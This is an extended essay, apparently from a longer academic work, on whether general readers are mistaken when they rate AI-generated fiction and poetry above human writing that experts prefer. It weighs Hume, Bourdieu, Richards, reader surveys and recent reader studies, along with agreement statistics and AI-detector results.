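The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith, in *Contingencies of Value* (1988), argues that literary value depends on readers' circumstances and has no fixed basis in the works. She objects to explaining one group's taste by the merits of what it likes and another group's by the defects of its members. For example, a critic might explain his own admiration for a novel by its structure and sentences, but other people's admiration for a thriller by their poor education or short attention span. According to a University of Alberta summary of the book, Smith thinks that academics treat the conditions under which they read as necessary and all other conditions as substandard. She holds that "the contested legitimacy of someone's evaluative authority" is at stake in any search for a universal standard.

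The case for saying that the readers were misled attributes their preference to haste and inexperience, and the experts' preference to what is on the page. But someone could as easily attribute the experts' preference to their training, and the readers' to what is on the page. Writers with graduate training have spent years in workshops where people praise restraint and cross out adjectives. They have read so many stories that an image most people would enjoy now bores them. A general reader could call this a kind of damage, and Mill's requirement that a judge be able to enjoy both of the pleasures being compared gives her some support.

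Smith's argument shows that both tastes need explaining, but not that the explanations will be alike. When two people disagree about the time on a distant clock, it may be right to explain one reading by the clock and the other by poor eyesight, as long as someone can test the second person's eyes without using the disputed reading. Smith's objection is therefore strongest when a critic's only evidence of a reader's defect is the disputed verdict.

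The University of Alberta page also criticizes Smith for treating the features of a work as products of each reader's interaction with it. It says studies of actual readers find that a text's formal features keep influencing how people read, and that readers outside the classroom read far more independently than her account of group norms would suggest. Blind comparisons support the point about formal features, since readers who don't know the source of two excerpts can only be responding to the words. Smith could still say that different people value the same words differently, and a defender of the general reader needs only that claim.

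### Bourdieu on class and schooling

In *Distinction* (1979), which drew on surveys of the French public, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argues that people's preferences in art, including those of experts, follow their class background and education. *Taste/Taste Culture* compares him with Thorstein Veblen, who also traced taste to competition for status. Veblen thought good taste brings honour because it signals money. Bourdieu thought it expresses cultural capital, which includes manners, know-how and educational credentials. Since people possess this capital unequally, a person's preferences reveal her social position: "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier."

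A taste is valuable as a signal partly because it is hard to acquire. Stanford Humanities Center's *Acquired tastes and the pleasures of imitation* gives the example of expert knowledge of obscure jazz, which takes time and money to acquire and therefore earns respect among people who care about jazz. A trained writer who winces at an ornate simile may likewise be showing that she belongs to a group that dislikes such things. She need not be doing it deliberately, and the habit can persist in a blind comparison where nobody is watching.

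Bourdieu's theory does not fully fit this dispute, because the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had also been to college. The groups differed in specialised training in writing, and class may have had little to do with the difference.

Explaining a judgment's social origins also doesn't prove it wrong. Mathematicians owe their ability to schooling and gain status from it, but that doesn't make their theorems less true. Other people can check a proof without knowing where its author studied. If nobody can check a literary verdict in a similar way, Bourdieu's explanation is more damaging to the experts, because shared schooling alone could account for their agreement. But general readers' tastes have social origins too, including school, advertising and the books their friends liked, so his explanation gives a reason to doubt the experts' authority but not to transfer it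 to anyone else.

### Why a reader should care what ideal critics like

Jerrold Levinson, in *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem* (2002), raises a difficulty that would remain even if everyone knew who the ideal critics were. Suppose a reader who is not an ideal critic enjoys one book and the ideal critics enjoy another. If she follows their advice, she may give up a book she likes for one that bores her.

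Levinson asks this as a defender of Hume, and his answer starts from masterpieces, the works that have passed the test of time and so can evidently give people exceptionally rewarding experiences. Ideal critics have the sensibility to appreciate these works fully, so their responses are a good guide to which other works can reward people in the same way. The reader therefore has a selfish reason to take notice, because the critics' preference suggests that she could be having a better experience than she has now. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* follows Levinson and treats a standard of taste as a way of predicting which works will give us most pleasure.

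The prediction is about how a reader would respond if she developed her taste. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that people's responses to art depend on their character and life history, and that developing one's taste changes that character. A person is therefore unlikely to know how an ideal version of herself would respond to a particular work. She may also reasonably decline to spend years training her taste. A critic's good record in judging Homer is only indirect evidence of how well that critic would judge a 450-word imitation of a living novelist.

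Levinson's answer is convincing as advice to a curious reader. He holds that a work's artistic value is its capacity to reward ideal critics, so a reader made a mistake only if she called the AI passage better written than the other and ideal critics would find less in it. A reader who only preferred the AI passage may be missing a greater pleasure.

### Whether ordinary people think a taste can be correct

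Philosophers since Hume have often assumed that ordinary people treat some judgments of beauty as correct and others as incorrect. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption on 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each person described something they found very beautiful, then imagined meeting someone who did not find it beautiful at all. Only 7% said that one of the two was correct and the other was not, while 41% said that both were correct, and 52% said that neither was and that it made no sense to talk about correctness.

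"One side must be correct" was the least popular answer in every region, chosen by between 4.8% of people in Europe and 22.0% in South and Southeast Asia. People disagreed more about the other answers. In East Asia 54.0% said that both sides were correct, which a contextualist or relativist might welcome, while 68.8% in South America chose the answer closest to Ayer's. More educated people were not more likely to agree with Hume that one side must be correct. Only 3.6% of those whose highest qualification was a master's or similar degree thought so, compared with 10.1% of those who had stopped at high school.

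The wording may have affected the results, since two people who say what they *find* beautiful do not contradict each other. Cova and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up with 214 people in the United States. When two people disagreed about whether a distant tower was round, 70.2% of participants said that one was correct and the other was not. When one person found a painting beautiful and the other did not, 13% said this. A further 103 participants read a version in which one person said that the painting *is* beautiful and the other said that it is not, and 23.3% of them said that one was correct and the other was not. The original wording therefore made people seem somewhat more relativist than they were, but only a minority thought that someone had to be wrong even when the wording was changed.

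These results give the general reader some support, because if most people do not think of a judgment of beauty as correct or incorrect, a reader who picks the AI passage is probably not claiming to have found the right answer. However, the study was about beauty, and literary merit also involves skill and sense. Participants considered a single favourite thing, whereas Hume's best examples compare very unequal authors. Someone who says that beauty is subjective might still refuse to call Ogilby the equal of Milton. Cova and colleagues also accept that people may behave as if some tastes were better while denying it when asked. Finally, a majority can be wrong about whether taste has a standard.

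### Study, advice and regret

The main objection to this view is that people behave as if tastes can be mistaken. Beardsley points out in *Tastes Can Be Disputed* that people do dispute tastes, and that critics give reasons for calling a work good or bad. People also take courses in literature, ask friends what to read, and feel embarrassed about the poems they loved at sixteen. If no taste can be mistaken, it is hard to see what they are trying to learn or why they should feel embarrassed.

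Cova and colleagues suggest explanations that don't require any verdict to be correct. A critic who gives reasons may be pointing out features of the work in the hope that others will see it as she does. People who call a taste bad may be judging the character it reveals, as they do with someone who enjoys racist jokes. Cova and colleagues cite research on guilty pleasures, in which people's guilt depended on what their enjoyment revealed about them and not on whether they thought the work was poor. This explains a good deal of embarrassment about taste, but it explains less well why someone might reread an old favourite alone and conclude that she had been wrong about it.

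Defenders of the general reader can best reply by giving up the claim that no taste can be mistaken. They need only the narrower claim that nobody's taste is mistaken just because it differs from someone else's. On Kölbel's theory, a reader can still be wrong from her own perspective, as she might be if she skimmed or misremembered a passage. Study then makes sense as a way to notice more of what she already cares about. Advice is useful when it predicts what she will enjoy, so a friend with similar tastes may be a better guide than an eminent critic. If she regrets an old verdict, MacFarlane's theory allows her to take it back by the standard she has now.

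This view does not easily explain why someone who has outgrown a book usually thinks that her taste has improved, whereas someone who stops taking sugar in tea thinks only that it has changed. A relativist can say that the reader's new standard ranks her new taste higher, but her old standard would have ranked her old taste higher, and neither standard has any special authority. The relativist can add that many people set out to change their taste because they wanted more from books than they were getting, so their later taste satisfies a wish they already had. That reply does not cover a general reader who is content with her taste and never wanted another.

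Even a reader who is content with her choice wants some things from a passage. A critic may therefore still be able to show her that her choice falls short of her own standard, as Hume's good critic does with a bad critic.

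## The view that parts of a literary verdict can be wrong

A third position, between the two already described, is that a reader can be wrong about parts of her verdict. People usually like a passage for reasons, and many of those reasons are beliefs about the page: what a sentence means, whether an image makes sense, whether a phrase is fresh or stock. On this view, such beliefs can be false, and a charge of evaluator error can succeed when they are. To show that a reader's choice falls short of her own standard, a critic has to find a belief of this kind, because the bare fact that she liked the passage can't be false. How much each quality should count towards the final verdict is a different question, and on this view the answer may be only taste.

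### One passage, taken apart

An invented passage shows how the division works:

> Marta set out two cups, one for herself and one for the brother they had buried in March. Somewhere a dog barked. Her grief was a staircase that had forgotten the taste of arithmetic. She would be fine, she told herself, she would be fine, she would be fine. The rain kept counting the roof tiles and losing its place. She drank from the only cup on the table and listened.

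Suppose a general reader prefers this to a plainer account of the same evening and explains why.

| Her reason | What it depends on | What could show it to be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It's touching that her brother is on his way." | What the words mean | The first sentence, in which he is dead |
| "The details all fit together." | Consistency | Two cups at the start and one at the end |
| "The staircase captures grief exactly." | Whether the image conveys anything | Her own inability to say what it conveys |
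| "The dog is an original touch." | How often other writers have used it | A search of published fiction |
| "I love the repetition." | What she enjoys | Nothing in the passage |
| "Strong feeling matters more to me than restraint." | How she weighs qualities | Nothing in the passage |

The first four reasons can be false, though some are easier to test than others. A defender might say that Marta had put the second cup away, and that the last sentence is a quiet sign that she has accepted the death. The critic would then have to check whether anything else in the passage supports that reading.

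The staircase image is harder to judge, since a patient reader can find some meaning in almost any pair of nouns. One fair test is to ask several readers separately what they learn about grief from the image. If their answers have nothing in common, and would fit equally well if the staircase had forgotten the smell of geometry, the image doesn't capture grief exactly. The rain that loses count is just as fanciful, but readers could easily agree that it describes an uneven patter on the roof. Someone who finds it too cute has a different taste from hers.

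Freshness can be measured, but only against a chosen body of writing. *MUSE* (2026) describes a story-writing system that uses scripts to find about twenty families of overused habits in Chinese prose, including clichés and too many dashes. The scripts count how often each occurs per thousand characters and compare the count with a percentile taken from a collection of masterworks. The count is a fact about the text, but the system's designers chose the masterworks and the percentile.

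A phrase can also seem new to a reader when other writers have already used it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* quotes a line from a prizewinning story, "The real story always lived in the spaces between what was said", as typical AI phrasing. The author's agency maintains that the work is his own. According to the newsletter, people who haven't learned to spot such phrasing might see nothing wrong with it. A reader can truthfully say the line surprised her, but if she calls it original, a search for earlier examples could prove her wrong.

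A mistake about one quality does not necessarily make the whole verdict wrong. Suppose the reader gives Marta's passage 8 for feeling and 7 for imagery, and the plainer passage 5 and 6. If both qualities count equally, Marta's passage wins by 15 to 11. The reader then decides that the staircase means nothing and lowers the imagery mark to 2, so Marta's passage loses by 10 to 11. But if feeling counts double for her, Marta's passage wins by 23 to 16 before the change and by 18 to 16 after it. Readers don't actually add up marks, but the example shows how two people can make the same mistake about an image while only one of them chooses wrongly by her own standard.

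### Richards and the unsigned poems

In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave students at Cambridge poems without their authors' names and collected written comments a week later. He published the results for thirteen poems in *Practical Criticism* (1929). The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes George Orwell's summary of the book in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Students praised a piece by Alfred Noyes that Orwell thought bombastic. A sonnet by John Donne disgusted one student, and another called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst he had ever read. Orwell concluded that many people who call themselves lovers of poetry cannot tell a good poem from a bad one. His evidence is mostly that they liked the wrong poems, which makes his argument circular.

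Richards's analysis is more useful, because he asked how each student reached a verdict. He listed ten difficulties, beginning with failure to make out the plain sense of a poem. In Donne's sonnet "At the round earth's imagined corners", the speaker first calls on the angels to wake the dead for the Last Judgment, then asks God to let them sleep a while longer so that he can repent. A student who missed that turn and complained that the speaker was impatient for the end of the world would have misread the poem, however good or bad it is.

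Three of the other difficulties can also involve misreading. Some people cannot hear the movement of a line when they read silently. Others judge a poem by the pictures its words happen to call up, or by their own memories. They are mistaken when they praise or blame the poem for something it does not contain. A man whose brother drowned may have good reason to avoid a cheerful poem about the sea, but he would be wrong to call it morbid.

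Richards also lists sentimentality and inhibition, which mean responding with too much feeling or too little. Both categories depend on a preference, because someone has to decide how much feeling is right and the words of the poem rarely settle it. His category of stock responses covers ready-made feelings that a subject such as home or motherhood sets off almost regardless of the words, and it includes both misreadings and differences in taste. A student who overlooks a poem's bitterness about home because the word makes him feel warm has misread it. Another student may read every line carefully and still enjoy a familiar feeling, in which case he just doesn't share Richards's preference for less familiar ones.

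The remaining difficulties are beliefs that readers bring to a poem: religious or political doctrines, assumptions about technique, and general theories of what poetry should do. A Christian who marks down an atheist's poem may have understood every word. Richards can call this a failure only if he also holds that a poem's doctrine should not count. His category of technical assumptions applies to experts as much as to students. A writer who learned in a workshop that adverbs weaken prose may condemn a paragraph for its adverbs without asking what they do there.

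Richards could separate these cases because he had the students' comments. Their mistakes are also hard to blame on haste, since they had a week.

### Difficulty mistaken for incoherence

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), which appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports*, is the poetry study that *Technologies of Literature* criticises for its preselected rating categories. Porter and Machery took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked ChatGPT-3.5, now long out of date, for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five for each.

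In the first experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems associated with one poet and guessed whether a human or an AI had written them. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly less than chance. In the second, 696 other people rated ten of the poems, half of them by AI, on 14 qualities using seven-point scales. The researchers told some participants that a human had written all the poems, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing.

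The AI poems scored 1.05 points higher than the human poems for overall quality and 1.17 points higher for rhythm, but not significantly higher for originality. Each of the five AI poems scored higher for overall quality than each of the five human poems. Participants rated poems lower when they thought AI had written them (0.81 points lower for overall quality), so they preferred the AI poems despite a prejudice against AI work.

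Porter and Machery write in their summary that non-experts mistook the complexity of human poems for incoherence generated by AI. Anyone who did so was wrong about the poem. But in their discussion they write that the AI poems conveyed a mood or theme more directly, and that the participants may not have had the time or interest to study difficult ones. A person who prefers an easier poem for these reasons is not necessarily mistaken.

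There is little direct evidence of a mistake. Participants in the first experiment could explain their guesses about who wrote each poem, and 144 explanations for human poems used some version of "doesn't make sense", against 29 for AI poems. But each group of poems received about 8,170 judgments, so the complaint appeared in fewer than 2% of the judgments of human poems. More people may have thought it without writing it down. Different people rated the poems, and the researchers did not test whether anyone had understood a poem before rating it.

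Some of the complaints were probably misreadings. One of the human poems, T. S. Eliot's satire on a now-defunct Boston newspaper, compares the paper's readers to a field of corn. Davis notes that four of the five genuine Chaucer poems were in Middle English. Someone who cannot read Middle English is wrong to say that such a poem has no meaning, but he can correctly say that it means nothing to him, and it would be odd to accuse him of error for preferring a poem he can read.

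The study does show that participants misjudged authorship. They tended to attribute the poems they liked to humans, and once Porter and Machery controlled for differences in the ratings, AI poems were no longer more likely than human poems to be judged human. The researchers knew where each poem came from, so they could identify these mistakes without relying on taste. This doesn't mean the participants were wrong to like the AI poems.

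In his reply to the study, Davis calls the AI poems staggeringly banal and says that none of the fifty contains an original thought, metaphor or phrase. He also finds lines that seem meaningless to him, such as "I felt the world amass" at the end of a stanza about a bird, and "Lost in thought and deep combat" in a poem about cafés. If he is right, readers who complained about the human poems also read real nonsense in the AI poems and mostly did not object to it. They may have missed it, or noticed it and not minded.

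Davis thinks it close to objectively true that a poem by Whitman in the collection is far better than one of the imitations, because measurable criteria would show it to be richer and more sophisticated. Yet he accepts that a preference for the cheerful, shallow poem "may be perfectly reasonable". Both judgments can be right if readers are free to give richness little weight. But then a measure of richness cannot show that the Whitman poem is better overall, so Davis's claim goes further than his criteria can support.

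He also points out that the human poems were mostly difficult, and suggests that Longfellow, Tennyson or Robert Frost might have done better. This would make a good experiment, because if general readers rated clear human poems as highly as the AI ones, a liking for clarity would explain most of the original result. Researchers could also ask people to paraphrase each poem, then look separately at those who had understood the difficult ones. As it stands, the study is better evidence of a liking for clarity than of a widespread mistake.

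### Nonsense that earns high marks

The opposite mistake is to find meaning in nonsense. Christoph Heilig, an academic at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, tested whether OpenAI's GPT models would rate such writing highly. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes the work, which had not been peer reviewed. Heilig began with a plain text about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions with words about the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and repeatedly asked the models to rate their literary quality out of ten.

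The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning switched on. One of the most extreme versions, which received a high rating, includes the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Heilig also added nonsense to arguments he asked the models to evaluate, which sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their assessments. That result is easier to call an error than the literary ratings, because a meaningless phrase gives no reason to accept or reject a conclusion, whereas a literary rating might reward sound or atmosphere instead of sense.

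*What is Good?* (2026) reports that a model's ratings fell when someone deliberately degraded the prose of famous authors. Making Virginia Woolf's voice generic lowered the score by 5.7, and simplifying F. Scott Fitzgerald's structure lowered it by 6.2. These results are compatible with Heilig's, because both fit an evaluator that responds more to style than to sense. Ratings rose when Heilig removed sense and added literary vocabulary, and they fell when Woolf's prose lost its style but kept much of its sense. The model may also have recognised such well-known authors, which would make its ratings a poor guide to how it judges unfamiliar prose.

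None of this shows that people make the same mistake. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in Heilig's work, told AFP that it was not clear to him that humans were so different. A researcher could test this by giving the same sentences to general and expert readers. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute describes a 2023 study that compared people's judgments of sentences with those of older language models. One pair was "That is the narrative we have been sold" and "This is the week you have been dying". People judged the first more likely to occur, while a model called BERT rated the second more likely. But these were judgments of how natural a sentence is, and a reader could easily find the second sentence unnatural and still think it the better line of poetry.

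A study of literary judgment would therefore need more than ratings. Heilig's versions became stranger and more ornate as they lost meaning, so the researcher would have to include equally ornate sentences that make sense. Readers would rate each sentence, say whether they thought it meant something, and paraphrase any meaning they found. A reader who gave a meaningless sentence a high mark and insisted that it had a clear meaning, but could not state it, would have made a mistake. A reader who said that it was gibberish but sounded wonderful would not have made that mistake. If the mistaken readers lowered their marks after trying to paraphrase the sentence, that would be good evidence that they had based their marks partly on its supposed meaning.

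*LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* gives an informal example involving human judges. Its writer questions how a Commonwealth Short Story Prize winner full of nonsensical metaphors could be praised for "lyrical precision", and suspects that an AI wrote the story. That suspicion is unproven, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since the writer accepts that people write incoherent metaphors too. If the metaphors mean nothing, the judges were wrong to call them precise, because a precise image has to specify something. Until someone goes through the metaphors one at a time, though, the post shows only that one reader disagrees with the jury.

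### Whether faults of style are also faults of meaning

Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, argues that meaning and style are "not cleanly separable". This challenges a division these examples might suggest, in which the meaning part of a verdict can be checked and the style part is a matter of taste. He compared a book-length memoir that ChatGPT generated in 2022 with part of *The Education of Henry Adams*, using about 30,000 words of each. He also compared about eight million words of AI writing with a random sample of human writing of about the same size.

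He counted sequences of up to four words and divided the number of different sequences by the total. A text that never repeated four words in a row would score 100%. Adams scored 98.9% and the ChatGPT memoir 75.6%. In the two larger bodies of text, the human writing scored 88.7% and the AI writing 68.8%. "As an AI" occurs 110 times in the memoir, and "despite these challenges" 16 times. Adams's most common three-word sequence, "he could not", occurs 22 times.

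Massaro then argues that a writer who uses fewer distinct sequences of words can express fewer ideas. This assumes that different sequences make different claims and identical sequences make the same claim. He calls the assumption coarse, and it is too coarse to support his conclusion. "He died" and "he passed away" say much the same thing, while "I'm fine" can mean opposite things on two pages of a novel. The figures also measure how varied a large body of text is, so they cannot show that any particular sentence is empty. A reader who compares two 450-word excerpts cannot know how often the same model has used a phrase elsewhere.

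One work in Massaro's own data shows that repetition is not always a defect. Only 41.8% of the four-word sequences in Samuel Beckett's *Lessness* are distinct, a far lower share than in the ChatGPT memoir, although *Lessness* is also much shorter. Beckett repeated himself deliberately, and Massaro agrees that repetition can be effective. The count measures how much a text repeats itself, but a reader still has to judge whether the repetition works.

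A weaker version of Massaro's claim is right, however. A stock phrase often replaces a specific description, so it can be a fault of style and also leave the reader less informed. The staircase in Marta's kitchen is bad style because it doesn't make sense. The checkable part of a verdict therefore includes a good deal of style. It is better to divide a verdict into what the words do, which readers can examine together, and how much that should matter.

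People who build evaluation systems do not always separate the parts of a verdict that can be wrong from those that are matters of taste. *POLARIS* (2026) describes training small models to write long stories. One item in its scoring guide penalises both clauses that sound plausible but mean nothing when examined and prose that piles up metaphors, even if each one is well made. A high penalty could therefore mean that a story contains nonsense or that it is more ornate than the guide allows. The guide exempts ornate prose that "earns its texture", but two readers who agree about every metaphor in a story could still disagree about whether the exemption applies.

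### When "you didn't notice" is only a difference of taste

The main danger for this position is that a critic can redescribe almost any difference of taste as a failure to notice something. If a reader likes Marta's repeated "she would be fine", the critic can say the reader has not noticed that it is "cheap". If the reader enjoys the rain counting tiles, the critic can say the reader has not noticed that the sentence is "trying too hard". Words like these sound like descriptions, but nobody who likes the sentence would accept them. If the critic could use them to prove a mistake, every preference he disliked would be an error, and the distinction between the two parts of a verdict would be useless.

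A critic can limit this move by asking whether the reader, once shown the feature, would agree that it counts against the text. The critic has to describe the feature in words that someone who likes the passage could accept, such as "the phrase occurs three times" rather than "the phrase is cloying." The reader must also be free to answer that she had already seen it, or that she had missed it and now likes the passage more.

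If the reader missed the second cup's disappearance and is annoyed when she notices it, she has found a fault by her own standard. If the critic points out that "she would be fine" occurs three times, she will probably say that she liked the repetition, and he then has no grounds for saying she erred. The staircase may or may not be a fault by her standard. She might admit that it means nothing and wish the writer had cut it, or say that she never took it to mean anything and enjoyed the oddity. In the second case, the critic can show only that the image is meaningless, which she does not dispute.

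Her agreement matters only when the question is how much a feature counts. If she thinks Marta's brother is alive, she is wrong about the story even if she refuses to admit it, and even if his death makes no difference to how much she likes the passage. A reader could be too stubborn to concede anything, or need months of practice before she could see what the critic was pointing to. Under the test, she would not be mistaken in either case, so the test will miss some mistakes. That is acceptable, because a looser test would let the critic count his own preferences as facts.

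The test can also show that an expert missed something. A trained writer might dismiss the rain sentence as decoration, then agree that it belongs there after a general reader points out that Marta is also trying and failing to keep count of who is left.

Readers may also agree with a confident critic about a fault they do not really see, particularly if they think they have poor taste. A researcher could check for this by pointing out real faults to some readers and invented ones to others. If both groups gave up their preferences equally often, that would show that they were deferring to the critic, and their agreement would not be evidence about the passage.

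## Whether expert verdicts can serve as the answer key

To say that general readers erred about writing quality, a critic needs a set of correct verdicts, and expert readers are the obvious source. Their verdicts would make a good answer key if experts mostly agreed, if they were responding to something in the text, and if their agreement didn't come only from having had similar teachers. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide most of the evidence. Their experts usually preferred human excerpts to those from prompted models, which were given only instructions and examples, but leaned towards excerpts from fine-tuned models, each further trained on one author's books. General readers rated the AI excerpts as better written in both cases.

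### How often two experts disagree

Three experts judged each pair of excerpts, one human and one AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like the measure Pang and colleagues used, is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

A is the share of pairs on which two judges agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Since κ = (A − C)/(1 − C), the judges disagree on a share of pairs equal to (1 − κ)(1 − C).

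For the writing quality of prompted pairs, the experts' kappa was 0.41. Converting this into a rate of disagreement requires a value for C, which depends on how the researchers coded the choices, and the paper does not specify this. Suppose they recorded whether each expert chose the human or the AI excerpt. The experts chose the human one about 73% of the time, and two people with that habit would agree by accident in about 60% of cases (0.73² + 0.27²). Two experts then disagree on 0.59 × 0.40, or about 23% of pairs. If the researchers instead recorded whether each expert chose the first or the second excerpt on the screen, C is 50% and two experts disagree on about 30%. The same calculation gives the other rates for writing quality:

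| Pairs | Experts' kappa | Two experts disagree on | General readers' kappa | Two general readers disagree on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | 0.41 | 23–30% | 0.08 | 45–46% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.67 | 16–17% | 0.12 | 37–44% |

General readers disagree at a rate close to the 50% expected by chance, so one reader's verdict barely helps predict another's. Experts agree much more, but their verdicts are still an unreliable answer key for prompted text. A panel of three is either unanimous or split two to one, and in a split panel two of the three pairings of judges disagree. The share of split panels is therefore one and a half times the rate at which two experts disagree, or 35 to 44% of prompted pairs. On those pairs, the majority would reverse if either of the two experts in it switched sides.

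Agreement among Pang and colleagues' annotators was typically 0.71 on reading questions and 0.12 to 0.21 on more subjective matters. The experts' 0.41 is about halfway between these figures, though the comparison is rough because the two measures differ. The readers of the excerpts had to choose one even if they thought the two equally good, so some of the disagreement presumably comes from pairs that were nearly tied. An answer key could include only the pairs on which all three experts agreed, much as Pang and colleagues dropped ambiguous questions. That would leave 56 to 65% of the prompted pairs, and a general reader could be wrong only about those pairs.

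The experts agreed more about the fine-tuned pairs, where they chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time. Anyone who trusts expert verdicts because experts agree should therefore trust them more on these pairs, where they favoured AI. However, the particular texts may partly explain the higher agreement. The fine-tuned comparison used only 30 AI excerpts, each appearing in three pairs, and covered 30 living authors instead of the full list of 50.

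Chakrabarty and colleagues expected general readers to agree less because their tastes are more diverse. Carelessness could have the same effect. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two 450-word excerpts takes about four minutes, so a person could skim both and stay in the study. Everyone had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, which must have exposed some of the people who were not reading, but someone could still read only the openings and find something to say about them.

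Even if individual general readers are inconsistent, a large group of them need not be. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average verdict of one panel of n judges would correlate with that of another panel of the same size:

R = nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ).

The formula uses the correlation between two single judges, and kappa is a reasonable substitute for it. For three experts judging prompted pairs, R is about 0.68. For the 19 general readers who judged each of those pairs, it is about 0.62, and 24 general readers would match the experts. A large enough panel of general readers could produce a key as stable as the experts', but the two keys would often give opposite answers on prompted text. So although poor agreement is a good reason to reject a key, we can't use high agreement to decide which of two stable keys is correct.

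### What the AI detector adds

To find out what the readers were responding to, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be AI-generated. Among prompted pairs, experts were much less likely to choose an excerpt for its quality if it had a higher score. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance fell from 69% at a score of 0.1 to 31% at a score of 0.9. For general readers, it rose slightly, from 44% to 56%. The score made almost no difference to which excerpt general readers judged closer to the real author's style.

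Pangram does not judge literary quality, yet it flags the same excerpts that experts reject. This agreement gives the experts less independent confirmation than Hume's wine tasters got from the key in the barrel, because Pangram's scores contain little information beyond whether a human or an AI wrote an excerpt. It gave nearly all human excerpts a score close to 0 and nearly all prompted AI excerpts a score close to 1. At the threshold the researchers used, it flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones.

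In the study, raising an excerpt's Pangram score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds that an expert will choose it by 0.13, the same as changing the authorship from human to AI. For general readers, the two figures are about 1.83 and 1.82. The detector result is therefore mostly the preference result in another form. Since Pangram analyzes only the words, its result confirms that something in them separates the two kinds of text, but it doesn't identify what the experts disliked.

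The researchers asked the language model Claude 4.1 Opus to list the clichés in each excerpt. Two of them reviewed the list separately, and only phrases both considered clichés were kept. Cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to these phrases, correlated with the Pangram score at 0.60. The researchers then estimated how much of the link between a high Pangram score and an expert's rejection was accounted for by cliché density. For prompted text, it accounted for 16.4% of the link, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%. For fine-tuned text, cliché density accounted for only 1.3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

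About three-quarters of the link remains unexplained. The experts may have been reacting to qualities that are harder to count, such as a narrator who explains too much. The 16.4% is still some evidence that they respond to a real feature of the prose, because they tended to choose the excerpts with fewer clichés, and the clichés had been identified by people who had no part in the verdicts.

Calling clichés a fault is a further step. The researchers' instructions to the model define clichés as phrases that "have lost their impact and originality through overuse". A search of published books can establish overuse, but whether a phrase has lost its impact depends on how much a person has read. The definition treats the experienced reader's response as a property of the phrase. A high count of stock phrases is therefore evidence against a general reader's choice only if she wanted original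 writing.

The experts may also have guessed that the prompted excerpts came from an AI and marked them down for it. The excerpts were unlabelled, but many people who work with prose knew ChatGPT's style by then. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the experts were probably detecting "AI-ness" in the style and rating quality lower because of it. They note that experts' verdicts on style and quality correlated at 0.64 for prompted text but only 0.39 for fine-tuned text, while for general readers the correlation fell much less, from 0.52 to 0.45. "AI-ness" covers clichés, purple prose and mixed metaphors, which an expert might dislike in anyone's writing. But if an expert recognised the source and stopped reading generously, the verdict partly reflected prejudice about the author. Asking experts to guess the author of each excerpt after judging it would help to separate this prejudice from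 dislike of the writing.

### The experts' reasons

The experts' written reasons are more useful than their verdicts alone, because other people can check the reasons against the excerpts. In one prompted pair, an MFA-trained writer and GPT-4o each imitated the novelist Tony Tulathimutte in a passage about a man called Kant who comes out to everyone he knows by email. All three experts preferred the human version. Two objected to GPT-4o's comparison of the following weeks to a spaghetti noodle, two to its comparison of email subject lines to tarot cards, and two to an ending that only repeated what the passage had already made clear. A general reader could confirm that the last lines restate Kant's disappointment, even if the repetition didn't bother her.

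The same reasons contain slips. One expert called the spaghetti "uncooked", though the passage describes it as "overcooked", soft and limp. Another asked why anything would unspool in Technicolor, and whether Kant's imagined scenes were stored on film. Technicolor is a film process and film comes on spools, so the image makes more sense than the expert allowed. None of the three mentioned that the human passage also uses a stale image when it compares Kant's hoped-for new life to "a beautiful patterned carpet rolling out before him". Expert verdicts can therefore include the same kind of checkable mistake as anyone else's, though these slips don't show that the experts chose the wrong passage.

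The experts and the general readers may also have been answering different questions. The on-screen instructions were to choose the excerpt with the better writing quality, considering coherence (how well ideas flow together), fluency (natural, smooth writing) and effectiveness. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons given by the same 28 experts and by 131 general readers. The general readers mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that one excerpt was easier to follow, while the experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

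Two of the three criteria on the screen are about flow and smoothness, so a general reader who chose the smoother excerpt was following the instructions, even though Chakrabarty and Dhillon describe general readers' concerns as surface-level. The experts can appeal to the third criterion, effectiveness, which is broad enough to include voice and imagery. Both groups understood the task but seem to have weighted the criteria differently, and the instructions set no weights. Using the experts' verdicts as the answer key would penalize general readers for not applying a weighting that nobody had given them.

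### Twenty-eight writers with similar training

The experts were also similar in age and training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon list 25 MFA students in fiction, one in nonfiction and one in poetry, plus one English PhD student. All were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and came from leading programmes, including those at Iowa, Michigan, New York University, Boston University and Columbia. They varied in gender and ethnic background, and several have since won fellowships or publishing contracts. But their choices cannot show whether older critics, editors of crime fiction or writers who never took a course would have chosen the same excerpts.

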